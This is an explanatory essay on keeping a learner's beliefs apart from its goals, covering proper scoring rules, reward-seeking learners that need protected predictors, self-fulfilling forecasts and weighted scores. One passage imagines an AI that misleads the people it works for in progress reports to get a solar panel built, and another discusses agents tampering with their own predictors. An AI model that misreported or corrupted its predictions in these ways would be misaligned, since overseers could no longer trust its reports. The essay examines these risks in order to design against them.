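# Keeping belief formation apart from practical goals in learners with limited resources

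## What does it mean to keep beliefs apart from goals?

Keeping beliefs apart from goals means that an agent's beliefs about the world should depend on its evidence, not on what it wants. A weather service breaks this principle if it raises its forecast of rain because farmers need rain, but a farmer who sows early because rain is forecast is only using a belief to make a decision. The principle is harder to follow for a learner, human or machine, with limited data, memory and time. Such a learner has to choose what to find out and how carefully. It makes those choices for practical reasons, and some of them distort its beliefs.

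### One forecast, several decisions

When a storm approaches a town behind a dike, officials can order an evacuation or leave people at home. Evacuating costs money and causes some deaths, through traffic accidents and among hospital patients who do not survive the move. Leaving people at home leads to far greater losses if the dike fails. The choice depends on the officials' credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, treated as a probability, such as how confident the officials are that a flood will come. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. In standard decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) summarises, an option's expected utility is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the credence in it and adding the results. The agent should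 choose the option with the highest expected utility.

For the evacuation, this reduces to a threshold. Leaving is better when pB is greater than K, where p is the credence in a flood, B is the losses that leaving would prevent if the flood came, and K is the cost of leaving whether it comes or not. The threshold for p is therefore K/B. In *Risk-Based Decision-Making for Evacuation in Case of Imminent Threat of Flooding*, Kolen and van Gelder (2018) calculated such thresholds for the west of Holland. They put the cost of an evacuation at €6 billion in lost economic activity plus 25 deaths, valued a life at €6.7 million, and assumed, optimistically, that people could move €12 billion worth of goods out of the water's way. The table gives their thresholds for an evacuation that would save 2,000 lives, next to an invented forecast of 18%.

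| What the officials count | Evacuate above | With a forecast of 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Lives only | 1.3% | go |
| Money only | 50% | stay |
| Lives and money | 24% | stay |
| Lives and money, with double weight on prevented losses | 12% | go |

Doubling the weight on what the flood would destroy, as in the right-hand column, changes the decision from staying to leaving, but the credence about the dike stays at 18%. (Doubling the weight on the downsides of leaving as well would return the threshold to 24%.) The credence should change with news about the water level or the state of the dike, but not with a new view of what a life is worth.

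Keeping the two numbers separate also helps people explain a decision afterwards. Kolen and van Gelder applied their rule to Waterproef, the largest evacuation exercise the Netherlands had ever held. The water authorities put the probability of a flood at 40–45%, a national team estimated that a full evacuation would save 8,000 lives, and the officials postponed the evacuation until the next day. On the cost figures above, the threshold for evacuating was between 9% and 12%. Read literally, the delay implies that the officials valued a life at €0.4 million or €1.9 million, depending on how much property people could save. But the officials had no cost figures, worried about their credibility if no flood followed, and were waiting for the threat to develop (the rule compares leaving with staying, and does not assess the option of waiting a day). It is hard to say which of these considerations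 decided the matter. Even this partial reconstruction would have been impossible if someone had lowered the forecast to fit the decision instead of recording it separately.

In the Netherlands, the weather institute KNMI and the water agency Rijkswaterstaat forecast water levels, and separate crisis teams decide what to do. A single learner can be divided in the same way. Its predictor forms beliefs and is corrected by what the learner observes, while its policy chooses actions and is tested by the results. In a person both are in one head, and in a learning machine they may share parameters, so that a correction meant for the policy also changes the predictor. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, has argued that a reward-seeking learner needs a predictor that the reward cannot influence.

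### Scoring a forecaster

Correcting a predictor means scoring it, and a badly chosen score introduces a goal other than accuracy. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, saw this in rain forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because they often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

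His answer, in the form now usual for a yes-or-no event, is the Brier score: the squared gap between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his own scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a measure of accuracy on which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her actual credence. The proof takes two lines. If her credence is p and she reports x, the score she expects is

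p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what she reports, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when x = p. So she does best only by reporting honestly.

Most ways of measuring a gap do not have this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome, without the square, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Her bosses would then get confident forecasts from someone who was not confident. The Brier score is one of many rules that avoid this. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy described the general form of proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a complete characterisation in 2007.

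Accuracy in this sense requires calibration, but it also requires telling apart the occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases, so that it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. To check calibration, Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated, compared each group with how often it had rained, and concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale. But if it rains on three of ten occasions, someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the wet occasions from the dry ones. On Brier's original scale those forecasts score 0.42, which is worse than the 0.19 scored by the actual forecasts for his ten occasions, which did distinguish wet from dry.

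Scoring can only identify the best of the predictions a learner can make. The set of patterns a learner can represent is its model class. Suppose a learner predicts dike failure from the water level using only straight lines. Real dikes hold up to a point and then give way quickly, a pattern no straight line can match. The learner's model class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the true pattern. However much data the learner gets, it will settle on a line that is too high at some water levels and too low at others. If the class contained the true curve, it would be well-specified, and with a sound fitting method the errors would shrink as more data came in.

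### Why a limited learner has to make practical choices

Everything so far assumes an agent that can work out whatever probability it needs. In a passage from the 1960s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates the problem with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so the theory requires her to compute it, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the effort of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not show, that any such theory would lead to paradox.

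Bounded rationality is the study of how agents reason and choose under limits of this kind, and how they ought to. Its founding paper is the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms have. He kept probabilities and pay-offs separate, as in the flood sum. He added that finding out which act leads to which outcome usually takes resources, so the agent must also decide how far to refine that knowledge.

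Simon's example is chess. In the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. Instead of examining them all, a player can start from clearly won positions and examine only the lines that might lead to one. Simon tried this on two positions and had to look at fewer than 100 lines in each. The wish to win determines which replies the player considers without changing what those replies would do to him.

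Philosophers have since extended the idea from action to belief. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) compares thinking with travel. It can be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even if you can, because walking takes more time and energy. A long calculation can be irrational for the same reason. More effort usually improves accuracy, but a simple rule sometimes predicts better than a complicated one because the complicated one fits the noise in its data. Thorstad develops this into a theory of rational inquiry in his book *Inquiry Under Bounds*. In his summary, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, he says that inquiry is an activity and that the right act is the one that promotes the most value. *Resource-rational analysis* (2019) offers a descriptive counterpart in psychology, treating human thinking as the best use of limited computing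 resources.

A sensible inquiry can still produce a wrong or incoherent belief, and Thorstad describes two ways to judge such a belief. On Simon's view, a belief is rational if appropriate deliberation produced it. Thorstad's own paper adopts the weaker view that processes and beliefs should be evaluated separately. A hurried doctor may then have been right to stop testing and still hold a credence that her test results do not support. Separate verdicts are more useful for keeping beliefs apart from goals, because on Simon's view a good excuse for haste can make a belief count as rational even when the evidence does not support it.

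A limited learner still has to choose how to allocate its time even if it treats every question alike, because giving every question equal time is itself an allocation. A flood forecaster who spends as long on next month's drizzle as on tonight's storm surge has allocated time badly.

### Three ways a goal can enter

A goal can choose which questions get effort, it can decide where unavoidable errors fall, or it can set the answer itself.

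A woman with a train to catch looks up the 8:14 and ignores the rest of the timetable. Her plans determine which train she looks up, but she believes the time on the board. Tomat (2024), in *Cilji omejene epistemske racionalnosti* ("The Goals of Bounded Epistemic Rationality"), makes this kind of selection part of the standard for epistemic rationality, so that a limited thinker aims at several kinds of cognitive success, including truth, but only on questions relevant to her. Selection becomes a problem when it depends on the answers. If the woman asks people on the platform until one of them says the train is on time, and then remembers only that reply, she will be too confident, even though each question she asked was fair.

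When some error is unavoidable, a learner's goals can determine where it falls. Suppose a kitchen thermometer reads 2 degrees low in ice water and 4 degrees high in boiling water, with the error changing steadily in between. Its only adjustment is a screw that shifts every reading by the same amount, so no setting makes it accurate at every temperature. A cook who roasts chicken sets it to be exact at 75°C, and it then reads 4.5 degrees low at freezing point. A neighbour who wants to check a fridge sets hers to be exact at 0°C, and it then reads 4.5 degrees high at 75°C. They have the same instrument and the same evidence about its faults, but they get different readings because they care about different temperatures. In the terms above, "shift everything equally" is a misspecified model class. If the cook tapes a card of corrections to the thermometer, she has a richer class, and her goal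 no longer conflicts with her neighbour's.

The remaining case is wishful thinking, where the goal supplies the content of the belief. A man who would like another coffee before his appointment decides that the drive takes twenty minutes, though it has taken thirty every time. The size of the distortion can be calculated for a forecaster whose employer rewards something besides accuracy. Suppose she is scored with the Brier penalty but also gets credit for sounding cautious, equal to b times the flood probability she reports. If her actual credence is p, the report that serves her best is p + b/2. With b at 0.2, she reports 28% when she believes 18%. Officials who evacuate at 24% will now do so, and they will have counted the harm of a flood twice, once when they set their threshold and again, without knowing it, when they relied on her forecast.

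Philosophers dispute whether a practical benefit can ever be a good reason for a belief, but designers have a clear remedy for wishful answers, which is to reward the predictor only for how well its predictions match what happens, as measured by a proper scoring rule. Choosing which questions to work on and where to accept errors is harder, because goals cannot be excluded from those decisions. A learner short of time must leave some questions alone, and a learner with a misspecified model class must be wrong somewhere. The evidence alone does not settle which omissions or errors would do the least harm.

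## Why would a reward-seeking learner need a protected predictor?

Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, conjectured that a learner generally needs predictions to make sense of its rewards, and that it must keep the part that pursues rewards from influencing those predictions. In the discussion that followed, he accepted one plausible counterexample. A learner that cares only about rewards could try to do without beliefs by repeating whatever worked and dropping whatever failed. Some methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, come close to this.

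### What an outcome teaches

Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback into improvement. A learner does something with many parts, finds out how well it went, and has to work out which parts to change.

A commuter predicts that her drive to work over a bridge will take 30 minutes, and it takes 40. She now knows that her prediction was too low, and by how much. Demski's first premise is that a predictor can always learn from observation which way to correct itself. The commuter's choice of route is harder to correct. She can't learn from this trip how long the tunnel would have taken, so she can't tell from it whether to use the bridge again. She also chose when to leave and where to buy petrol, and she can't tell which of these choices slowed her down. Demski's second premise is that a learner can't tell from its reward what the alternatives would have brought.

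She can fill the gap with a prediction. If she expects the tunnel to take 50 minutes, then 40 on the bridge is a good result. Many reinforcement learners work this way. In actor-critic methods, the standard example, a predictor learns from what happens to estimate how much reward lies ahead, and the policy shifts towards actions that improve the estimate.

Suppose that the commuter's estimate for the tunnel also drifts towards whatever makes her pleased with her mornings. If it reaches 90 minutes, every drive over the bridge will look like a success, and she will never take the tunnel and find out that she is wrong. The feedback on her policy will keep improving while her journeys stay the same. Demski concludes that a learner seems to need two layers, an "incorruptible" one that learns to predict and another that uses those predictions to learn how to act.

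### Parasites

Demski's precedent comes from the 1970s, when the computer scientist John Holland began work on learning classifier systems. These programs consist of many small rules, and Holland wanted the useful ones to gain influence through a kind of economy. Under an early scheme called the bucket brigade, a rule that produced a good output earned virtual money and passed some of it to the rule that had activated it, which did the same. A rule could therefore earn money by setting up a success several steps later.

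The scheme rewards a rule for coming before a useful rule, whether or not it helped. Suppose a useful rule earns 10 coins each time it fires and passes 3 to the rule that activated it. Another rule can collect those 3 coins by activating the useful rule when it would have fired anyway. Demski calls such rules parasites and reports that the problem proved hard to solve. A rival school stopped crediting single rules and evolved whole sets of them according to their overall performance, which meant giving up Holland's aim of learning continuously from experience.

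A reader of Demski's essay suggested testing for parasites by rerunning the system without them, citing the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member of a team according to what they add. Demski replied that a learner that experiences each day only once cannot rerun it. It needs a model to estimate what would have happened, and it cannot learn that model from credit that it needs the model to assign. The parasites involved no false beliefs about the world, so they are only an analogy for a corrupted predictor. They do show how a system can go wrong when its parts can gain credit they have not earned.

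Demski argues for a protected layer but also explains why he dislikes it. The policy seems like the natural part of a limited learner to make practical choices, such as which predictions to work on and how much computation to use on them. But if the policy can choose what the predictor works on, it may also be able to distort the predictor's answers.

He also has a theoretical objection. Classical decision theory can justify having beliefs on practical grounds. Its complete class theorem shows that an agent will end up choosing as if it had probabilities if it accepts any change that makes it better off in some situation and worse off in none. The two-layer learner has no such justification, because it needs good predictions before it can learn what is useful, including whether good predictions are useful.

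### Learning to act without a predictor

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the most direct challenge by pointing to REINFORCE, which has no separate predictor. REINFORCE is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its average reward. The learner picks an action according to its current probabilities, then makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward it received.

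A choice between two actions shows how this can work. Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let θ be the adjustable number behind it, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so that raising θ makes A more likely. Apart from a step size, REINFORCE adds (1 − p) times the reward to θ after A and subtracts p times the reward after B. If the rewards are a and b, the average change is

p(1 − p)a − (1 − p)pb = p(1 − p)(a − b).

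The average change in θ reflects the difference between the two rewards, although the learner never sees both on the same occasion. But the individual updates are noisy. If A gives a reward of 10, B gives 8 and p is 0.5, then θ rises by 5 after A and falls by 4 after B, for an average gain of only 0.5. If a predictor estimates the reward at 9, and the learner subtracts 9 from each reward before updating, the average gain is the same, but in this simple case the noise disappears because θ rises by 0.5 after either action.

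The same example shows which prediction errors are dangerous. If the predictor gives 5 instead of 9, the learner's corrections are noisier but have the same average. But when rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, a learner often has to rely on predicted rewards for each action. If the predictor then wrongly predicts 11 for B, the learner will shift towards B, the worse action, and more repetition won't help. A policy that could raise the predictions for the actions it already favours would cause this kind of error.

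Demski at first objected that REINFORCE only works if experience comes in separate episodes, such as games of chess, so that the learner knows when it has received all the rewards for a set of actions. Shah proposed a version without episodes, in which each reward counts towards all earlier actions, with less weight on those further back. Demski agreed that this was a plausible counterexample. Such a learner will sometimes penalize an action for bad outcomes it did not cause and sometimes reward it for good ones it did not cause, but these errors should average out. Demski still suspected that the averaging requires the learner to meet similar situations many times. People rarely face decisions such as choosing a career or evacuating a town often enough for that.

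The noise can be a serious handicap when many parts of a system learn at once. Gupta, Mihucz and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Credit Assignment in Neural Networks using Reinforcement Learning*, revisited an old idea that treats every node of a neural network as a separate agent, learning by REINFORCE from one shared reward. They found that the standard method learned sub-optimal solutions, even with techniques for reducing the noise. This setting is harder than a single policy choosing actions, so the result does not refute Shah. Developers now often train language models by giving a whole answer one score and crediting that score to every fragment of text in the answer. But those models have already learned to predict text, so their success is not a clean test of learning without a predictor.

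Demski himself raised another counterexample, evolution. It improves behaviour without predicting anything, because it tries many genomes in parallel and compares them by reproductive success. An individual animal cannot learn this way during its life, since the method depends on some animals dying. Shah asked why a learner with a good reward function could not learn the same way. Demski answered that it would have to take several actions at each step and see the result of each, and an ordinary learner lacks that information.

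These replies make it hard to argue that every reward-seeking learner needs a predictor. The argument is much stronger for a learner that has few attempts and waits a long time for its rewards.

### How much influence is safe?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thought the separation Demski proposed could be partial. In the discussion, he compared his beliefs to a pocket calculator, a tool that helps him reach his goals without having those goals itself. He suggested that the reward-seeking part of the brain influences where a person looks, what she reads and whom she talks to. He also suggested that it has some control over how fast the predictive part learns from a given moment and which memories the brain replays. An error on an important prediction then leads to a bigger correction, but the correction still moves the prediction towards what happened. The next section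 examines whether this importance weighting is harmless. In his account, other circuits flag some events as important whatever the reward-seeking part does, so it cannot switch off attention to bad news. Byrnes offered this as a sketch of the brain, without experimental evidence.

A policy that controls what the learner looks at can still search in a biased way, like the woman who asks people on the platform until one of them says her train is on time. Demski's remedy is to give the predictor information about what the policy is doing. Suppose each person says "on time" with probability 0.8 if the train is on time and 0.3 if it is late, the answers are independent, and the initial credence that it is on time is 50%. A predictor that receives one "on time" and ignores how it was obtained will raise its credence to 73%. If it takes into account that she would have asked up to five people and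 passed on only a favourable answer, its credence should rise only to 55%, because she would get at least one such answer 83% of the time even if the train were late.

Demski gives a theoretical example of a predictor with this ability, the logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that sets its probabilities through a market of betting strategies. He says that an agent using one cannot reliably fool it as long as the hardware and inputs stay intact, because the inductor learns about the agent's plans and compensates. Such a predictor avoids false confidence, but it cannot recover the answers that the woman threw away.

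Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, described a framework in which the separation disappears altogether. In place of credences, her agent has what Kosoy calls a fuzzy belief, which gives every possible environment a plausibility between 0 and 1. It judges a policy by the lowest value, across all environments, of

expected utility + 1 − plausibility.

An environment with plausibility 0.7 therefore counts as 0.3 better than it is, and affects the choice only if it would be quite bad. To revise the plausibilities after an observation, the agent also has to fill in what would have happened if it had observed something else, and it uses its utilities to choose how. So two agents with the same evidence but different goals can end up with different fuzzy beliefs.

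This may be a good way to act cautiously, and Kosoy judges it by regret, meaning how much worse the agent does on average than the best available policy. The framework is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all rational agents must keep the two jobs apart. But a plausibility of this kind isn't a credence, so people with different goals can't share it as a forecast. Officials with different values can each combine a weather institute's flood probability with their own costs, but they couldn't use one of these plausibilities that way.

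Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, merges the two jobs in the opposite direction by treating actions as ways of making strongly held predictions come true. Demski was unsure what to make of it, but he suspected that the process that learns the predictions might effectively be the protected layer.

In the essay, Demski also worried that if one layer of a two-layer learner tries to maximise utility and the other accuracy, they are "two different consequentialist agents", each choosing actions for their results. A learner that could redesign itself might have reason to remove the division, even though it had needed it to learn. A commenter replied that an ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve its accuracy, and does not search for ways to become more accurate. Demski agreed that he had over-dramatised the point. He now described the predictor as machinery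 that sits underneath the agent and makes no plans of its own, but that the agent must not be free to manipulate.

Whether an agent would tamper with its predictor depends partly on how well it understands itself. Byrnes and Demski agreed that a simple learner would not know how to, and that a very capable one would see why it should not, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. They expected the danger to come from learners between these two levels of ability.

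### One reward for the whole system

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes (2021) describes what could happen to a learner with no protected layer. He imagines a man called Ned whose entire brain learns from one rule: when something very bad happens, change every connection in whatever way makes it less likely to happen again. On a camping trip, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule makes him less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider when he sees one.

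How bad this is depends on where the reward comes from. If the bad event is a bite, failing to see spiders will lead to more bites, and further learning should restore Ned's ability to see them. If the bad event is the sight of a spider, not seeing spiders does prevent what the rule penalizes. Byrnes has this second situation in mind when he discusses the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate many of the brain's reward signals. He thinks they do little or no learning, because otherwise they would learn to produce pleasant signals regardless of what was happening. In his account, low-level perception learns purely by prediction.

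Separate signals can also help when no self-deception is involved. A young songbird has to learn to sing and to decide how much time to spend practising. The reward for learning the song should be higher when the song sounds better, but the reward for deciding to practise should be higher when it sounds worse, because a poor singer needs more practice. No single reward does both jobs well, and Byrnes says that evolution solved this by sending different signals to different parts of the bird's brain.

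Byrnes applies the same idea to a future AI that is trying to invent a better solar panel and reports on its progress. If one reward covers both tasks, the AI may choose its words to get the panel built, even if that means misleading the people it works for. He would train the part that chooses words on a separate signal for clear and honest communication, though he admits he has no specific plan for this.

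Byrnes was responding to *Reward Is Enough*, a paper by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, which argued that maximising reward could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. He accepts this as a claim about evolution, which produced brains by something like reward maximisation, but disputes it as a description of how a brain learns during its lifetime. His examples combine thought experiments with a reading of neuroscience, so they give reasons to expect wishful thinking in a learner with a single reward but don't show how common or severe it would be.

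### When a forecast changes the outcome

The policy can threaten the predictor, but a predictor can also cause trouble by itself if its forecasts affect the events it predicts. In that case, whether the commenter is right that a predictor need not plan depends on how the predictor learns.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and nervous readers withdraw their money. If the published probability is q, let the true probability be r = 0.1 + 0.8q. The forecast is accurate once people have read it only when q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5, but that forecast also has the worst expected Brier score.

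| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

The expected score is still (q − r)² + r(1 − r), but the last term is no longer fixed. The newspaper can make it smaller by pushing the bank towards certain collapse or relative safety. Substituting for r gives 0.25 − 0.6(q − 0.5)², which improves as the forecast moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so the newspaper can score as well by ruining the bank as by saving it.

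What the newspaper's predictor learns depends on how it uses the score. Suppose it covers many similar banks and adjusts its forecast each time to match how often runs occurred. If it starts at 0.9, runs will occur in 82% of cases and it will move to 0.82. Runs will then occur in about 76% of cases, and so on down to 0.5. This method corrects the forecast towards the truth, treating each set of outcomes as given. If the predictor instead tries different forecasts and keeps the ones that score best, as a policy does with its rewards, its forecast will move away from 0.5 until it reaches 0 or 1. A proper scoring rule is therefore not enough to keep a predictor honest, and the learning method must also give it no credit for changing the outcome.

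*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019) explores this kind of problem through an informal story about a prediction machine. The problem can arise even if the machine is not optimising for influence. Someone might often ask such a machine what she is going to do, and tend to follow the answer when she can. Her behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make her more regular still. The machine has changed how she lives, even though every correction made its predictions more accurate.

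In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied how general this conflict is. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once she has made it, as 0.5 does in the bank example. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one on which only the honest report is best when forecasts have no influence), there are cases where only one fixed point exists and another forecast scores better. This can happen even when a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the true probability. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations with a version of the Brier score, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

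The problem remains under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. This score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened. She will not claim certainty, because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. But in the bank example she would still do best to publish about 96% (or 4%), even though the true probability would then be 87% (or 13%).

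Specially designed scores can do better for yes-or-no events. Every proper score corresponds to a convex curve G, such that a forecast q has an expected score of G(q) + G′(q)(r − q) when the true probability is r, with higher scores now being better. If r rises by s for each unit increase in q, then any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

q − r = s · G′(q)/G″(q).

The left-hand side is the forecaster's error, so the designer needs a curve that makes the ratio on the right small. With G(q) = e^(kq), the ratio is 1/k. In the bank example, s is 0.8, and setting k to 80 gives a best forecast of 0.55 and a true probability of 0.54. But this makes the score very lopsided, with a small misreport near 1 penalized over 10³⁴ times as heavily as the same misreport near 0. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that when there are more than two possible outcomes, no scoring rule can bring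 the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point.

They find more promise in changing how forecasters learn or compete. Prediction markets lead to fixed points, or close to them, and so does repeatedly refitting the forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced. Another option is to score the predictor only when nobody sees its forecast. The predictor then gains nothing by influencing the outcome, but it estimates only how likely a run would be if the newspaper published nothing.

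An honest forecast may still do harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the probability of a run depends on the forecast, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the two are equal. A forecaster who wants the best Brier score would announce that a run is certain, which makes the true probability about 95%. A predictor that only corrects itself towards the truth would avoid that exaggeration. But if its first forecast was slightly above 60%, it would drift up to 90%, and if it was slightly below, it would drift down to 10%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but whether the bank probably fails depends on where the predictor happened to start.

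Byrnes and Demski have since discussed what to do about such cases. Byrnes suggested calling a system purely epistemic if it is corrected according to whether things are true or false, rather than good or bad. Demski replied that this training could still produce a system that uses its predictions as actions. He considered a stricter definition, under which the system adjusts its beliefs to match the world but never changes the world to match its beliefs, though he did not fully endorse it as a design. A widely trusted predictor that ignored its own influence could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling forecasts.

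When several forecasts would each prove accurate, though, using a goal to choose among them need not distort the predictor, because none is favored on accuracy. Byrnes had no objection to a separate mechanism for making this choice, and Demski wanted predictors to tell people about the alternatives and leave important choices to them. In the bank's case, the predictor could privately tell a regulator that either 10% or 90% would be accurate if published, and let her decide which to announce.

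## Does caring more about some predictions distort them?

Caring more about some predictions does not distort them if the learner can hold any credence and the importance of each prediction does not depend on the outcome. If the importance does depend on the outcome, the learner scores best with a credence that its evidence does not support.

An importance weight is a factor that makes an error on one prediction count more than an error on another. In Byrnes's sketch of the brain, such weights made important errors cause bigger corrections. A weather service uses them when it judges its forecasters mainly on storms.

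### Weights set in advance

Suppose a forecaster predicts both tonight's flood and tomorrow's drizzle, and her employer multiplies her Brier penalty on the flood by nine. If her credence in a flood is p and she reports x, every expected penalty is nine times what it was without the weight, so the smallest is still the one at x = p. The weight makes a misreport more expensive, but the honest report remains the best one. The drizzle forecast has its own penalty, which she can minimise separately. (A learner with limited capacity may have to give up accuracy on one question to gain it on another, which is the subject of the next section.)

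The weight can also vary from night to night. The employer could count errors more heavily when the river is already high at noon, as long as the forecaster knows the noon level when she reports. But the weight must not depend on the report itself. If errors counted ten times as much whenever she reported more than 50%, she would report 50% or less even when she was fairly sure of a flood.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

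Now suppose that the employer counts her error nine times if a flood comes and once if it doesn't. Writing w1 for the weight when the event happens and w0 for the weight when it does not, she expects a penalty of

w1·p(1 − x)² + w0·(1 − p)x².

Raising x slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 2w1·p(1 − x) and increases the second at a rate of 2w0·(1 − p)x. Her best report is where the two rates are equal:

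x = w1·p / (w1·p + w0·(1 − p)).

Suppose an event has probability p = 0.1, and a learner's squared error is multiplied by w1 = 9 if the event happens and by w0 = 1 if it doesn't. The learner minimizes its expected penalty by reporting p·w1/(p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0) = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5. That report has an expected penalty of 0.45, compared with 0.738 for an honest report of 0.1.

The weights multiply her odds of a flood by w1/w0, here from 1:9 to 1:1. Anyone who knows the weights can divide the reported odds by the same factor to recover her credence. The report does harm when people mistake it for her credence. Officials who evacuate at a 24% chance of a flood would then do so whenever her actual credence was above 3.4%.

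A simple predictor can make the same mistake without trying to improve its score. Suppose it keeps a running estimate of how often floods come and updates it after each night. Because floods matter more, it moves the estimate 0.9% of the way towards what happened after a flood, but only 0.1% after a quiet night. If floods come on 10% of nights, the estimate will settle around 0.5, five times too high, because that is where the rare large rises balance the frequent small falls. Byrnes's scheme is therefore safe if the brain sets the speed of learning before the outcome, but not if the shock of a bad outcome sets it.

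A designer who wants missed floods to cost more than false alarms can still get honest reports, but has to adjust both penalties together. The philosopher Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, points to a method for building such rules by Merkle and Steyvers. One rule of this kind has a penalty of 3(1 − x)⁴ if the flood comes and 6x² − 8x³ + 3x⁴ if it does not. Someone who rules out a flood that comes gets a penalty of 3, while someone who is certain of a flood that never arrives gets only 1. But as x rises, the expected penalty changes at a rate of

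12(1 − x)²(x − p),

which is negative below p and positive above it, so the honest report is still the best. The rule puts more weight on errors among low probabilities, whether or not a flood comes. (A later section explains proper scores as averages over many decisions.)

### The forecaster's dilemma

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as the peak water level, and spread probability over its possible values. Outcome-dependent weights distort these forecasts in the same way. Let g(y) be the forecaster's actual probability density for the level y, and let the employer multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the level that occurs. Her best report is then the density

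f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

The forecaster multiplies her density by the weight and rescales the result so that it adds up to one. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that this holds for every proper score.

In the most extreme and most common version, the weight is 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else, so the employer judges forecasters only on the occasions when disaster struck. A forecaster then scores best by giving no probability to anything short of a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2017) and found it throughout public discussion of forecasts. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted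 six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a signal that a good forecaster could know and noise that nobody could predict. The noise had twice the variance of the signal, and the outcomes followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knew the signal and described the remaining uncertainty correctly. Another ignored the signal and always reported the overall distribution. An "extremist" knew the signal but always added 2.5 to it.

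The table shows their average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. The CRPS is the sum, over every possible threshold, of the Brier score for the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be at or below that threshold. The last column shows the results with the remedy described below.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the largest 5% | All outcomes, scored on high thresholds |
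|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Adds 2.5 to the signal | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist's forecasts are much the worst of the three over all outcomes, but the best on the largest 5%. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and on average only a third of that comes from the signal. The honest forecasts for them therefore centre on about 0.7 and the extremist's on about 3.2, which happens to be closer to 2.1. The honest forecaster looks too cautious because the employer has selected occasions when noise pushed the outcome up. If the employer instead selected the occasions when she forecast 0.7, the outcomes would average 0.7. The problem is worst when little is predictable. When the signal was strong enough, the honest forecaster also did best on the extreme outcomes.

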